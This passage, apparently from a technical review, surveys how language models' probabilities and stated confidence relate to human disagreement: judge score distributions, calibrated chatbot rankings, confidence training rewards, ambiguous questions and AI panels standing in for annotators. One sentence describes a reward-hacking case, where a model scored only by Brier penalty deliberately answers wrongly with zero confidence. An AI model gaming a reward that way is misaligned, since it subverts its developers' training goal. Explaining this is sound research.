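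Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two approaches with four judges, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges scored replies one at a time without reasoning, using the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the RewardBench dataset from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama's from 72.2% to 79.3%.

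Almost all of that gain comes from breaking ties. With the mode, GPT-4o tied on 17% of the items, and each tie counted as half a correct answer. The mean picked the right reply on 72% of those items, which accounts for 3.7 of the 4 points. The same calculation for Llama accounts for 6.7 of 7.1 points. The probabilities therefore carry information about slight preferences, but this doesn't make them calibrated.

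A second result comes closer to measuring calibration. On MT-Bench, where several people judged each pair, Wang and colleagues averaged the human judgements and measured the squared error against that average. Using the mean of each model's scores instead of the mode cut GPT-4o's error from 0.145 to 0.097 and Llama's from 0.142 to 0.104. The mode is a weak baseline here because it can express only a win, a loss or a tie. To compare the mean scores with the human average, they divided the difference between the means by a measure of the scores' spread. They did not fit this calculation to human votes, and doing so might reduce the error further.

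These probabilities carry less information when the judge reasons before scoring. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench was 0.103 when it answered directly and 0.039 when it reasoned first. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the judge committing to one line of argument, after which the probability of the final score mostly reflects whether that score fits the argument. Using the mean, judges were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. Small judges choosing the better of two replies still usually needed to reason first.

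In Li and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, reasoning lowered the squared error of the untrained judges' *stated* confidence on both models. The two results are compatible because a judge can write "70%" after an argument that raises doubts and still give the token "70" a probability close to 1.

### Counting repeated verdicts, including ties

If one line of reasoning does not show a judge's uncertainty, a developer can sample many lines of reasoning and count the verdicts. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) examines how to combine these counts when the judge may also declare a tie.

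Allowing ties reduced Gemini-2.5-Flash's preference for the first translation in a test on 336 pairs that people had rated as equal, each shown in both orders. When it had to choose, it picked the first translation 385 times and the second 287 times. With ties allowed, it picked the first 220 times and the second 199 times, and called 253 ties. But the number of ties depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Across three similar prompts, Gemini's tie rate ranged from 12% to 38%, so the raw share of ties is a poor guide to how often people would call the replies equal.

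Dadkhahi and colleagues correct for this with a small statistical model. Suppose that $n$ samples give $a$ votes for A, $b$ for B and $c$ ties. They compute a margin and a measure of how common ties were:

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{a+1}{b+1}, \qquad t = \ln\frac{c+1}{n+1}$$

The probabilities of the three possible human labels are then proportional to

$$A: e^{\beta s}, \qquad B: e^{-\beta s}, \qquad \text{tie}: e^{\eta+\gamma t}$$

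The three numbers $\beta$, $\eta$ and $\gamma$ come from a set of human-labelled items, usually 50 to 100 of them, and a proper score determines the fit. Finally, the method chooses the verdict with the lowest expected error, where confusing A with B counts as 2 and confusing either with a tie counts as 1. If all three fitted numbers were 1, two sets of 12 votes would give these results:

| Votes for A, tie, B | Chance of A | Chance of tie | Chance of B | Expected error of "A" | Expected error of "tie" | Verdict |
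|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 2, 1 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.81 | A |
| 5, 3, 4 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.71 | Tie |

A majority vote would choose A both times.

With 12 samples from Gemini-2.5-Flash, this method had a lower average error than majority voting on all eight tasks. The error fell from 0.65 to 0.45 on questions of fact from RewardBench 2, but only from 0.53 to 0.50 on Chinese-to-English translations. The gain on factual questions was large because 53% of the reference labels were ties, while majority voting predicted ties for only about 6% of the pairs. Dadkhahi and colleagues made those ties by pairing two acceptable replies or two unacceptable ones, so the ties do not represent divided opinion.

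The method also learns from labelled examples that majority voting doesn't use, so it should have some advantage. Putting the same examples in the judge's prompt worked much less well on the one task for which the paper plots that result.

On the Chinese translations, Dadkhahi and colleagues compared the judge with eight human raters, testing each against the majority of the others. The judge beat four of the eight with two samples per item and seven with 12. This shows that the judge is good at predicting a consensus. But a rater who sees translations differently from most colleagues can do worse on this test without making a mistake, and 12 combined samples vary less than one person's answer. Dadkhahi and colleagues report the errors of the final verdicts, so their results don't show whether the probabilities behind those verdicts match how people's ratings are divided.

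The fitted numbers don't always carry over to other tasks. Those fitted on the Chinese translations worked well on the English-to-German ones, but those fitted on English-to-German usually made results worse on the Chinese ones. Using numbers from translation on RewardBench 2, or the other way around, rarely helped. A team would need to label new examples for each kind of task, and probably after any change to the prompt.

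### Ranking models by win probabilities

Developers often want to rank chatbots more than to judge any one reply. On public leaderboards, people choose between two chatbots' replies, and their choices are converted into Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. An AI judge can supply the verdicts much more cheaply, but Kargi and Salinas (2026) show in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* that hard verdicts exaggerate the gaps between chatbots' ratings.

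Suppose people prefer one chatbot to another 60% of the time, a gap of 70 Elo points. If an AI judge scores the better chatbot slightly higher in 80% of comparisons and each of these counts as a full win, the gap becomes 241 points. Across eight judges, using hard verdicts like these consistently made the ratings of strong chatbots too high and those of weak ones too low.

Kargi and Salinas replace each verdict with a probability. The judge scores both replies from 1 to 10 on six criteria, in both orders, and the average difference $s$ becomes a win probability:

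$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta s}}$$

They fit the single number $\beta$ to human votes on chatbots other than the one they are rating. With $\beta = 0.5$, a lead of two points on the scoring scale counts as 0.73 of a win. They use one human vote per comparison and exclude ties, which make up about 40% of the votes.

| Judge | Mean error, hard verdicts | Mean error, win probabilities |
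|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.4 | 17.1 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 55.9 | 15.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.4 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.0 | 13.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.9 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.5 | 16.7 |
| Average of all eight judges | 45.9 | 17.9 |

The errors are in Elo points, averaged over 55 chatbots. The order of the chatbots hardly changed, so most of the gain comes from correcting the scale of the ratings. Shrinking the final ratings by one well-chosen factor might produce much of the same gain.

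This is still good evidence that a judge's probabilities can be calibrated to real human votes without retraining. People agreed with the judges' choices 53% of the time when the score difference was small, but 85% when it exceeded four points. For Qwen3-32B, the best-calibrated judge, fitting $\beta$ cut the ECE from 0.14 to 0.03. The ECE uses individual human votes, so it doesn't penalise a judge for reporting the true share of votes.

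Kargi and Salinas also give each rating an interval intended to contain the human-based rating 90% of the time. With win probabilities, the typical interval is 74 to 143 points wide, depending on the judge, compared with 132 to 261 without them. A chatbot rated 74 points above another should win 60% of the time, so even intervals this narrow can't separate chatbots of similar strength.

The method partly failed on French data. For the two Qwen judges, the size of the score difference barely predicted whether people would agree, and the fitted $\beta$ fell to about 0.13. This pushed every win probability towards 0.5 and the ratings closer together. Qwen3.5-27B's mean error fell from 83 to 48 points, but its rank correlation with the human leaderboard also fell, from 0.85 to 0.66. A developer who looked only at the error would have concluded that the ratings had improved. Qwen3-32B also changed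 its preferred reply in 47% of comparisons when the order was swapped, a warning sign that can be detected without human votes.

For five other judges, a $\beta$ fitted on the mostly English data worked almost as well on the French data as a newly fitted one. But the intervals from the mostly English data contained the human-based rating for the French data only 82% of the time until Kargi and Salinas recalculated them with French votes.

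### Using label probabilities in statistical studies

Social scientists use language models to label large collections of text and then compare the labels across groups, for example to see whether left-leaning news outlets publish more opinionated sentences than centrist ones. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested whether such comparisons become more accurate when researchers use a model's probability for each label instead of only its top label. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for these probabilities on news sentences, possible hate speech and reports of protests.

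Two of the datasets had several human votes per text. In all six comparisons, the models' probabilities were closer to the vote shares than their top labels were, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is an easy test to pass, because a top label used alone gives zero probability to every other label people chose. GPT-5.6 Luna's probabilities on hate speech were highly concentrated, and using them instead of its top labels reduced the divergence only from 0.293 to 0.268.

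In a more demanding check, using the news data, sentences that a model labelled "factual" with higher probability generally had more human votes for "factual", and the same was true of "opinion". There was no such pattern for sentences labelled "mixed", the category where it would be most useful for a judge's uncertainty to be informative.

Replacing human labels directly with probabilities gave more accurate group comparisons than top labels in only five of nine cases. The results became consistent once Wang and Li used human labels on a sample of the texts to correct the model's errors:

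$$\tilde{Y}_i = g_i + \frac{S_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - g_i)$$

Here $g_i$ is the model's value for text $i$ and $Y_i$ is the human label. $S_i$ is 1 if the text is in the human-labelled sample and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is its chance of being chosen for that sample. If people label a tenth of the texts, each error they find counts ten times, to represent errors in the texts they didn't label. The better the model's values predict the human labels, the less the result depends on which texts were sampled.

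With this correction, probabilities beat top labels in all nine cases and reduced the error by 3% to 21%. Wang and Li also tried a stronger version, which first learns from the sample how the model's output relates to human labels, and the advantage of probabilities was then 0.6% to 4%. For the news and protest data at small budgets, this was equivalent to needing about 6% to 12% fewer human labels. For hate speech, the saving ranged from nothing to about 6%.

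These gains don't require calibration. A model whose probabilities for a category are all too high can still help if it gives higher probabilities to the texts that people are more likely to put in that category. When Wang and Li simulated probabilities that contained no more information than the top label, the advantage disappeared in the stronger version.

The correction can also add error, because a few hundred human labels bring noise of their own. On hate speech and protests, the uncorrected probabilities had a lower average error than the stronger correction in five of six cases. On the news data, however, the correction reduced the average error of Qwen3-32B's probabilities from 16.8 to 11.3 percentage points. Researchers who skip the human labels can't tell whether their uncorrected probabilities are the more accurate ones.

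## Whether models can state their own confidence when a question has several answers

Developers usually train and test a chatbot's stated confidence, such as "80% sure", by marking its answers right or wrong. This works when a question has one right answer, but if it has several, or if its wording allows two readings, someone has to decide what counts as right before anyone can check the confidence.

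### How developers train stated confidence

Without training, a model's stated confidence can be very inaccurate, as when Lail's judge was most confident about the dice it had no information on. An early remedy was to teach a model its own success rate. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to write a confidence after each answer to an arithmetic question. The target for each question was GPT-3's success rate on that type of question. If the model solves 70% of one type of subtraction problem, it learns to write 70% after all of them, including the easy ones.

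A success rate is a soft label, but it describes the model rather than people. If the model gets a subtraction right 70% of the time, the target is 70% even if everyone in the annotator pool can do it. The target goes out of date when the model improves.

Newer methods use reinforcement learning and need to know only whether each answer was right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward for a correct answer:

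$$r = y - (c-y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $c$ is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The reward is highest when the model states $c = p$, and it rises with $p$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With $p = 0.7$, stating 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.49, and stating 1 gives 0.40. The $y$ term is necessary because a model rewarded only for its Brier score could get the maximum reward by deliberately answering wrongly and stating a confidence of 0.

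Stangel and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, reward confidence with the logarithmic score instead. Simply adding a logarithmic penalty to the correctness reward $y$ would discourage hard attempts. An answer with a 20% chance of being right, reported with 20% confidence, would score −0.30 on average, while a certainly wrong answer reported with 0% confidence would score 0. Under the Brier version, the 20% answer scores 0.04 on average, so it is still better than the wrong one.

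Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, tried Damani and colleagues' reward on the small model Qwen3-4B. ECE fell from 0.425 to 0.318 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.630 to 0.254 on questions with free-form answers, though the trained model was still far from calibrated. Accuracy was about the same as after training on correctness alone (57% against 56% on multiple choice, 33% against 34% on free-form).

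A developer can also train confidence without an answer key. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions. They measured what share of the other samples did not contradict an answer, then added a matching phrase to it, such as "likely" for a share between 55% and 70%. After training on these hedged answers, the 13-billion-parameter model OLMo2 scored 0.78 for how well its hedges matched its own samples, where 0.5 means no relation. Before training, it scored 0.52, or 0.58 when the prompt asked it to express uncertainty. This target again depends only on the model's own answers, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time learns to call it certain.

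### Three figures for one ambiguous question

Nahum and colleagues use the example "When did the series The Office end?" The American series ended in 2013 and the British one in 2003. Suppose that 80% of the users who ask this mean the American series. Suppose also that 60% of the annotator pool would answer 2013, 10% would answer 2003, and the rest would give a wrong year. A model that knows all this could attach three different figures to each answer:

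| Claim | 2013 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| "My answer is acceptable" | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "This is the answer you meant" | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| "A person would say this" | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Only the bottom row is a soft label in the sense of a distribution of human judgements. The figures for acceptable answers add up to 2, so they can't be a probability distribution over answers. The claim that *most* people would say 2013 is also different, because it is about which answer would win a vote.

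The confidence that a model learns depends on the answer key. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, the best confidence for "2013" is 1 if the key accepts both 2003 and 2013, 0.8 if it contains only the year that the user meant, and 0.6 if it contains only a random annotator's answer. If the key lists only 2013 for every user, the model also learns that 2003 is wrong, even for a user asking about the British series.

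Training on the model's own samples works better for some of these cases than others. Asked to name a desert animal, a model might say a camel in one sample and a scorpion in another. These answers don't contradict each other, so Eikema and colleagues' method can still give both high confidence. But 2013 and 2003 do contradict each other as answers about The Office, so how much the model hedges would depend on how its samples split between the two years.

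### Tests with more than one right answer

*MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) introduced a test of 2,042 questions that each ask for several answers, such as the judges in the first season of a talent show. The model lists its answers and then states one confidence score from 0 to 100. The researchers used AUROC to measure how well these scores separate right from wrong answers. AUROC is the chance that a right answer has a higher score than a wrong one, and it would be 50% if the scores were random.

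Across five models, including GPT-4, stated confidence scored 62% on questions with one answer and 59% on MAQA, whose questions have several. Agreement among five repeated responses scored 79% and 78%, respectively. Stated confidence was weak in both settings, mostly because the models nearly always gave a figure above 80%, and having several answers made it only slightly worse.

MAQA is narrower than its description suggests, though. Almost half of its items list 5 to 15 yes-or-no questions, and the model must pick those whose answer is "yes". Each of these items has one correct list, so a model that can answer correctly should give the same list every time. This helps explain why agreement among responses worked so well. If a model could instead name any one of several right answers, its responses could differ and all be correct. The comparison also uses different questions in the two settings,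 so a difference in difficulty could hide or exaggerate the effect. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so it can't show whether they are calibrated.

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) added soft labels to questions from MAQA and from AmbigQA, a set of questions with more than one reading. They estimated each answer's probability from how often the relevant facts occur together in text. Measures of uncertainty that worked well on unambiguous questions did little better than chance at finding where a model's probabilities were wrong. This was true of measures based on the model's probabilities, its internal activity, or disagreement among several models.

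A small calculation shows why a spread of answers stops being a warning sign. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct distribution and the model's:

| Model's probabilities | Entropy | Error if only A is right | Error if the correct split is 50–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.61 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

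The model with the higher entropy has the larger error when only A is right but no error when the correct split is even, so entropy alone can't distinguish the two situations. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) summarises the proof as showing that measures based on consistency or on several models are guaranteed to track ignorance only when there is no ambiguity.

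Tomov and colleagues' soft labels reflect how often each answer is mentioned in text. If writers mention the American series ten times as often as the British one, the American answer gets a high probability, even on a British television forum where most users mean the British series. The labels are a better target than a single answer for studying ambiguity, but they don't measure what users mean or what annotators would say.

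### The same questions in three versions

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, rewrote each of 539 questions from MAQA's general-knowledge part in three ways, so that they could compare versions of the same question rather than different questions. One version has a single right answer. Another has several and asks for any one of them, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third omits a necessary detail, for example by replacing a name with "that region". GPT-5 drafted the versions, and people checked and corrected them.

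They then ranked the answers of five models by confidence and measured how accuracy improved as they discarded the least confident ones. The prediction–rejection ratio in the table is 1 if all the wrong answers are discarded before any right ones, and 0 if the ranking is no better than random.

| Confidence measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with underspecified questions |
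|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Entropy over the meanings of samples | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

When a question has several right answers, a model's correct answers look uncertain. If four answers are equally good, a model that has learned all of them may give each a probability of 0.25, which looks the same as a guess among four candidates. When a question is underspecified, a model tends to settle on one reading and repeat it. Goloburda and colleagues plot an example in which Gemma-3-12B appeared more certain of its answers to underspecified questions than of its ordinary mistakes.

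Stated confidence fell the most of the 16 measures when questions had several right answers, and it fell in all five models. It went from 0.86 to 0.30 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.76 to 0.08 for Llama-3.3-70B. The other measures varied more across models than their averages show. For example, the ratio for the token-probability measure barely changed in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B but fell from 0.71 to 0.21 in Llama-3.3-70B.

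Part of the fall may come from the marking. GPT-4.1 was marked wrong on only 44 of the 539 several-answer questions, so a few acceptable answers missing from the reference list could change its ratio considerably. This problem would affect the strongest models most, because they make the fewest real errors. It is unlikely to explain the whole fall in stated confidence, because the weaker models showed a fall too.

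Goloburda and colleagues count an answer to an underspecified question as wrong unless the model asks for clarification or declines to answer, which the models did at most 3.5% of the time. But the prompt told them to provide "only the answer" in one sentence, which discourages asking. A model could also guess what the user meant. One example in the researchers' instructions takes a question about the first club to win three named European football competitions and replaces the names with "all three of those tournaments". Many football fans could still work out the answer, and a model that gave it with high confidence would be right about the intended meaning but marked wrong.

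For Qwen and Llama-3.3-70B, stated confidence did partly reflect missing details. It was their best measure on the mixture that included underspecified questions, with a ratio of 0.53 for both. The study tested no reasoning models, and all its models were at least a generation old when it appeared, so current systems may do better. The test also marks every answer as right or wrong, so it can't show whether a stated confidence of 0.8 matches the share of users who meant the question that way.

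### Stating a probability for every option

A model asked for a single confidence can ignore the other possible answers. Wang and colleagues (not the group that averaged judges' scores) instead ask the model to list every possible answer and give them probabilities that add up to 1. For questions without fixed options, the list includes "None of the above", which covers the probability of any answer not listed. The most probable answer becomes the model's answer. Wang and colleagues compared this method with asking for one confidence and with asking for two guesses, each with its own probability. The table shows ECE.

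| Model and questions | One confidence | Two guesses | Every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, multiple choice | 0.263 | 0.178 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4.1, free-form | 0.277 | 0.186 | 0.100 |
| DeepSeek-V3, multiple choice | 0.241 | 0.195 | 0.143 |
| DeepSeek-V3, free-form | 0.285 | 0.242 | 0.094 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | 0.425 | 0.393 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form | 0.630 | 0.570 | 0.331 |
| Qwen3-4B after training, multiple choice | 0.318 | 0.261 | 0.180 |
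| Qwen3-4B after training, free-form | 0.254 | 0.153 | 0.093 |

On multiple-choice questions, prompting Qwen3-4B to give a probability for every option helped more than training it to state one confidence. Some of the gain comes from making the probabilities add up to 1, which lowers the highest one and so reduces the models' overconfidence. When Wang and colleagues dropped that requirement, GPT-4.1's ECE on multiple choice rose to 0.223. When they then rescaled the probabilities themselves, it fell to 0.109, lower than when the model was told to make them add up to 1. But GPT-4.1's AUROC also rose, from 65% with one confidence to 76% with every option. Lowering every confidence by the same amount can't raise AUROC, so asking about every option also helped the model tell its good answers from its bad ones.

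The method failed on competition mathematics, where a model usually works towards one result and has no natural list of alternatives. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 73% to 67%, and its ECE rose from 0.239 to 0.305. Training with the reward raised accuracy to 74% and lowered ECE to 0.205.

Wang and colleagues scored their results against one correct answer per question, so the improvement may not carry over to questions with several. Both factions in the English Civil War are acceptable answers, but probabilities that add up to 1 can't give both a confidence of 1. A model that knows the subject perfectly might give each 0.5 and look badly underconfident. Such probabilities do suit the question about The Office, where they can represent how often users mean each answer (0.8 and 0.2) or what share of people would give each answer. A developer could compare the model's stated probabilities with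 either soft label, much as Li and colleagues compared judges' probabilities with vote shares.

### Estimating the readings before the answers

To decide whether to ask "Which series do you mean?", a system needs an estimate of how ambiguous the question is. A common method is to write several clarified versions of the question, have the model answer each one, and measure how much the answers differ. If the model has information about only the American series, it may answer 2013 to every version, and the question will look clear. A clear question can also look ambiguous, because differently worded versions with the same meaning can produce different answers.

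Nahum and colleagues measure a question's ambiguity without using its answers. A language model writes clarified versions of the question, groups those that mean the same thing, and estimates the probability of each meaning. The ambiguity score is the entropy of these probabilities. If the American series has a probability of 0.8 and the British one 0.2, the entropy is 0.50 nats.

They tested whether this measure gives ambiguous questions higher scores than clear ones. Averaged over three datasets, its AUROC was 63.3%, compared with 60.9% for the best method that uses answers. Asking the model directly whether the question was ambiguous gave about 58%. Most of the advantage came from questions about databases, where different correct queries can express the same meaning. On AmbigQA, the two kinds of method scored almost the same, at 67.0% and 66.7%. Leaving out the answers also meant that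 the models wrote only between a quarter and a twenty-sixth as much text.

The saving is more impressive than the improvement in detection, since 63% is not far above chance. The measure can also flag ambiguity that makes no difference to the user. "The tallest building in the world" has several possible definitions, but the same building may be the tallest under all of them. Nahum and colleagues scored their estimates against yes-or-no labels for ambiguity, not against soft labels. Their method produces a probability for each reading, which could be compared with the share of users who mean that reading, but the datasets don't contain these shares.

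### Correcting confidence with predicted ambiguity

If spread among answers means different things on clear and ambiguous questions, a system could interpret it differently in each case. Staliūnaitė and colleagues train one small network to predict errors on clear questions and another to predict them on ambiguous ones. A separate classifier estimates the probability $\hat{a}$ that a question is ambiguous, which decides how much each network counts:

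$$\hat{c} = (1-\hat{a})\,E_u + \hat{a}\,E_a$$

Here $E_u$ and $E_a$ are the error scores from the networks for unambiguous and ambiguous questions. The inputs are measures based on token probabilities and repeated samples, so this method corrects confidence from outside the model and does not train the model to state it. The table gives the prediction–rejection ratio for answers from Qwen3-14B. TriviaQA is a set of quiz questions, most of which have one answer.

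| Input and dataset | No ambiguity information | Dataset's ambiguity labels | Predicted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over meanings, AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| All six measures, AmbigQA | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| Entropy over meanings, TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| Mutual information, TriviaQA | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |

The predicted labels often work better than the dataset's labels, which is odd if ambiguity is what helps. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest this is because a probability is more informative than a yes-or-no label. But in the bottom row, the dataset's labels gave no benefit, while the predictions nearly tripled the ratio. The classifier uses other information about the model's responses, so its output probably also contains direct clues about errors. With all six measures available, the gain on AmbigQA was only 0.016.

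Even that result may be slightly optimistic because, as they acknowledge, they chose the networks' settings for AmbigQA and TriviaQA on the same questions they used to report results. The test used no soft labels. It counted an answer as right if it matched any listed reference, so it concerns whether an answer is acceptable.

To find how a language model represents ambiguity, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, give it pairs of sentences, one ambiguous and one rewritten to be clear, and record the numbers it computes at each layer. The average difference between the two sets of numbers gives a direction associated with ambiguity. Adding this direction during processing makes the model more likely to call a sentence ambiguous, and subtracting it makes the model less likely to do so.

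Adding or subtracting the ambiguity direction improved calibration only occasionally. Nikas and colleagues therefore developed a training method, DART, that lets the model change along the ambiguity directions and penalises other changes to its internal activity. They report that it improved calibration more than ordinary fine-tuning, with little or no loss of accuracy. It also beat the same procedure with random directions, which is evidence that the gain depends on the choice of directions and not only on restricting the training.

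Whether the trained model is responding to ambiguity in each question is less clear. Most of the improvement came from reducing overconfidence, which would help on clear questions too. In one example from Nikas and colleagues, adding the direction led a model to call a question about the "current Dalai Lama" slightly ambiguous because several people have held the title, although "current" had already settled which one. In their main experiments, they take confidence from token probabilities because stated confidence was less well calibrated in preliminary tests. They judge that confidence by whether the model's answer is correct, including on multiple-choice tests with one right option, and don't compare it with how people split among the answers.

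## Whether variation among AI outputs can stand in for disagreement among people

Asking a hundred people to label an item takes time and money, but a language model can answer the same question a hundred times in minutes. A developer can sample one model repeatedly, tell it to play a different person each time, or put the question to several models. If 70% of the answers are A, the soft label for A is 0.7, just as it would be if 70% of human annotators had chosen A. Such labels would make up for the shortage of human votes in most datasets, provided that AI outputs vary as people's judgements do.

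### Votes from one model playing many people

Li and colleagues, who trained judges with Brier and logarithmic rewards, define the target as a share of human annotators, but they took their roughly 110,000 votes from Gemini-2.5-Flash. They set the temperature to 1 and put a randomly chosen persona in the prompt to widen the range of answers and reduce the influence of any one prompt.

The "population" in the paper's main results is therefore Gemini with a list of personas. Suppose people split 70–30 on a pair of replies while Gemini's votes split 95–5. A judge that reports 0.95 has no error on the paper's test, though it misses the human share by 25 percentage points. The experiment is still a fair test of the training method, which is meant to work for any target distribution. But the reported errors measure only how well a judge predicts Gemini, not how closely Gemini matches people.

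### Noise within a person and differences between people

People's votes vary for two reasons. One person may answer the same question differently on different days, and different people may hold different views. Lail separates these for numerical ratings, and the same can be done for a choice between A and B. If annotator $a$ picks A with probability $\pi_a$, and $p$ is the average of these probabilities over the pool, the variance of a single vote is

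$$p(1-p) = \text{average of } \pi_a(1-\pi_a) + \text{variance of } \pi_a$$

The average is noise within people, and the variance of $\pi_a$ is the difference between them. Three very different pools can produce the same 70–30 split:

| Annotator pool | Within people | Between people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 70% of the time | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 70% always pick A and 30% always pick B | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
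| Half pick A 90% of the time and half 50% | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

As Lail points out, one label per person isn't enough to separate the two parts of the variation. Someone who only wants to predict the next vote doesn't need to separate them, because only the total matters. But a developer who replaces people with a model has to ask what produces the model's variation and why its total should match the total among people.

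| Source of AI variation | Closest human counterpart | What determines its size |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples from one model | One person's inconsistency | The temperature and the model's own probabilities |
| Different personas | Differences between people | The list of personas and how strongly the model reacts to them |
| Different models | Differences between people | Which models the developer picks and how much training data they share |

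Variation among a model's outputs depends partly on the sampling temperature. If a model chooses between two one-token answers and gives answer A a probability of 0.7 at a temperature of 1, about 70% of its samples will be A. At a temperature of 0.5 the figure is 84%, at 2 it is 60%, and at 0 every sample is A. The developer can therefore get almost any degree of variation among samples by changing a setting unrelated to the annotators.

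Personas look more like a real pool of annotators. A developer can also easily ask each persona the same question several times and measure the variation within and between personas, which researchers rarely do with people. But the variation between personas depends on what the developer wrote. If 30 of 100 personas come with a stated preference for short replies, about 30% of the votes may go to the shorter reply because of that choice. To match a real pool, the developer would have to know how common the preference is among real annotators and whether the model exaggerates it.

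### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Using several models avoids the dependence on temperature, since each model can give its single most probable answer. But models learn from overlapping data, and they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose $m$ votes each have variance $v$, and any two of them have correlation $r$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{v}{m}\big(1+(m-1)r\big)$$

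Independent votes would have a variance of $v/m$, so the panel is worth only this many of them:

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)r}$$

For 32 judges with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 32/16.5, or about 1.9. Adding more judges can't raise it above $1/r$, which is 2 in this case.

| Correlation | 5 judges | 32 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 32.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 10.0 |
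| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. The other Li and colleagues, who assembled the panel of 32 judges, took 1,000 items from each of the three parts of ChaosNLI and asked every model for one label at a temperature of 0. They also tested a different panel of 32 on 1,000 online comments from the Civil Comments dataset, each of which at least 50 people had rated as toxic or not. They measured the panels' worth in two ways:

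| Measure | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes, from shared errors against the majority label | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Random human votes with the same squared error | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 1.5 |

On ChaosNLI, the effective votes in the top row correspond to correlations between 0.43 and 0.49. The bottom row compares the panel's label shares with the human shares. On MNLI, the panel's squared error was 0.197, about what a developer would get by asking two or three random people. Li and colleagues project that doubling the panel to 64 judges would add at most 0.12 of a human vote on any of the three ChaosNLI tasks.

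The bottom row can be low even if no judge makes a mistake. When people split 70–30, a panel that unanimously gives the majority label has a squared error of 0.18, compared with 0.42 for one random human vote, so the panel is equivalent to 2.3 human votes. Judges will often agree unanimously on the majority label if each gives its most probable label. The top row is better evidence of shared mistakes because it counts only departures from the majority label. On a contested item, however, some of those departures will be a reasonable minority reading that the models share.

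Varying how the question looks does only a limited amount to break up the overlap. When Li and colleagues reordered the answer options for one judge at a time, the judge's new answers overlapped with the rest of the panel more than random label changes at the same rate would have in 86 of 91 comparisons. Choosing the panel carefully works better. Starting from the five or seven most accurate models, they replaced at most two with less accurate but less similar ones, and the panels' label shares moved closer to people's on all four datasets. Finding those replacements requires human votes, though.

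Subtracting an average bias would not help much either, because a constant bias towards some labels made up 11% of the panel's squared error on MNLI, 5% on SNLI and almost none on αNLI. The rest of the error varied from item to item.

Repeated samples from one model run into a different limit. Each new sample is independent once the model and prompt are fixed, so the share settles down quickly, but it settles on the model's probability. Take the pool that splits 70–30 and the model that answers A 95% of the time. The expected squared errors, added over both labels, are as follows:

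| Votes | From people | From the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.420 | 0.220 |
| 10 | 0.042 | 0.135 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.126 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.125 |

One sample from the model is better than one human vote because it is less noisy, but four human votes are better than any number of samples. With 1,000 samples, the standard error of the model's share would be 0.7 percentage points, so the target would look very precise despite being 25 points off.

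### Evidence that models disagree where people do

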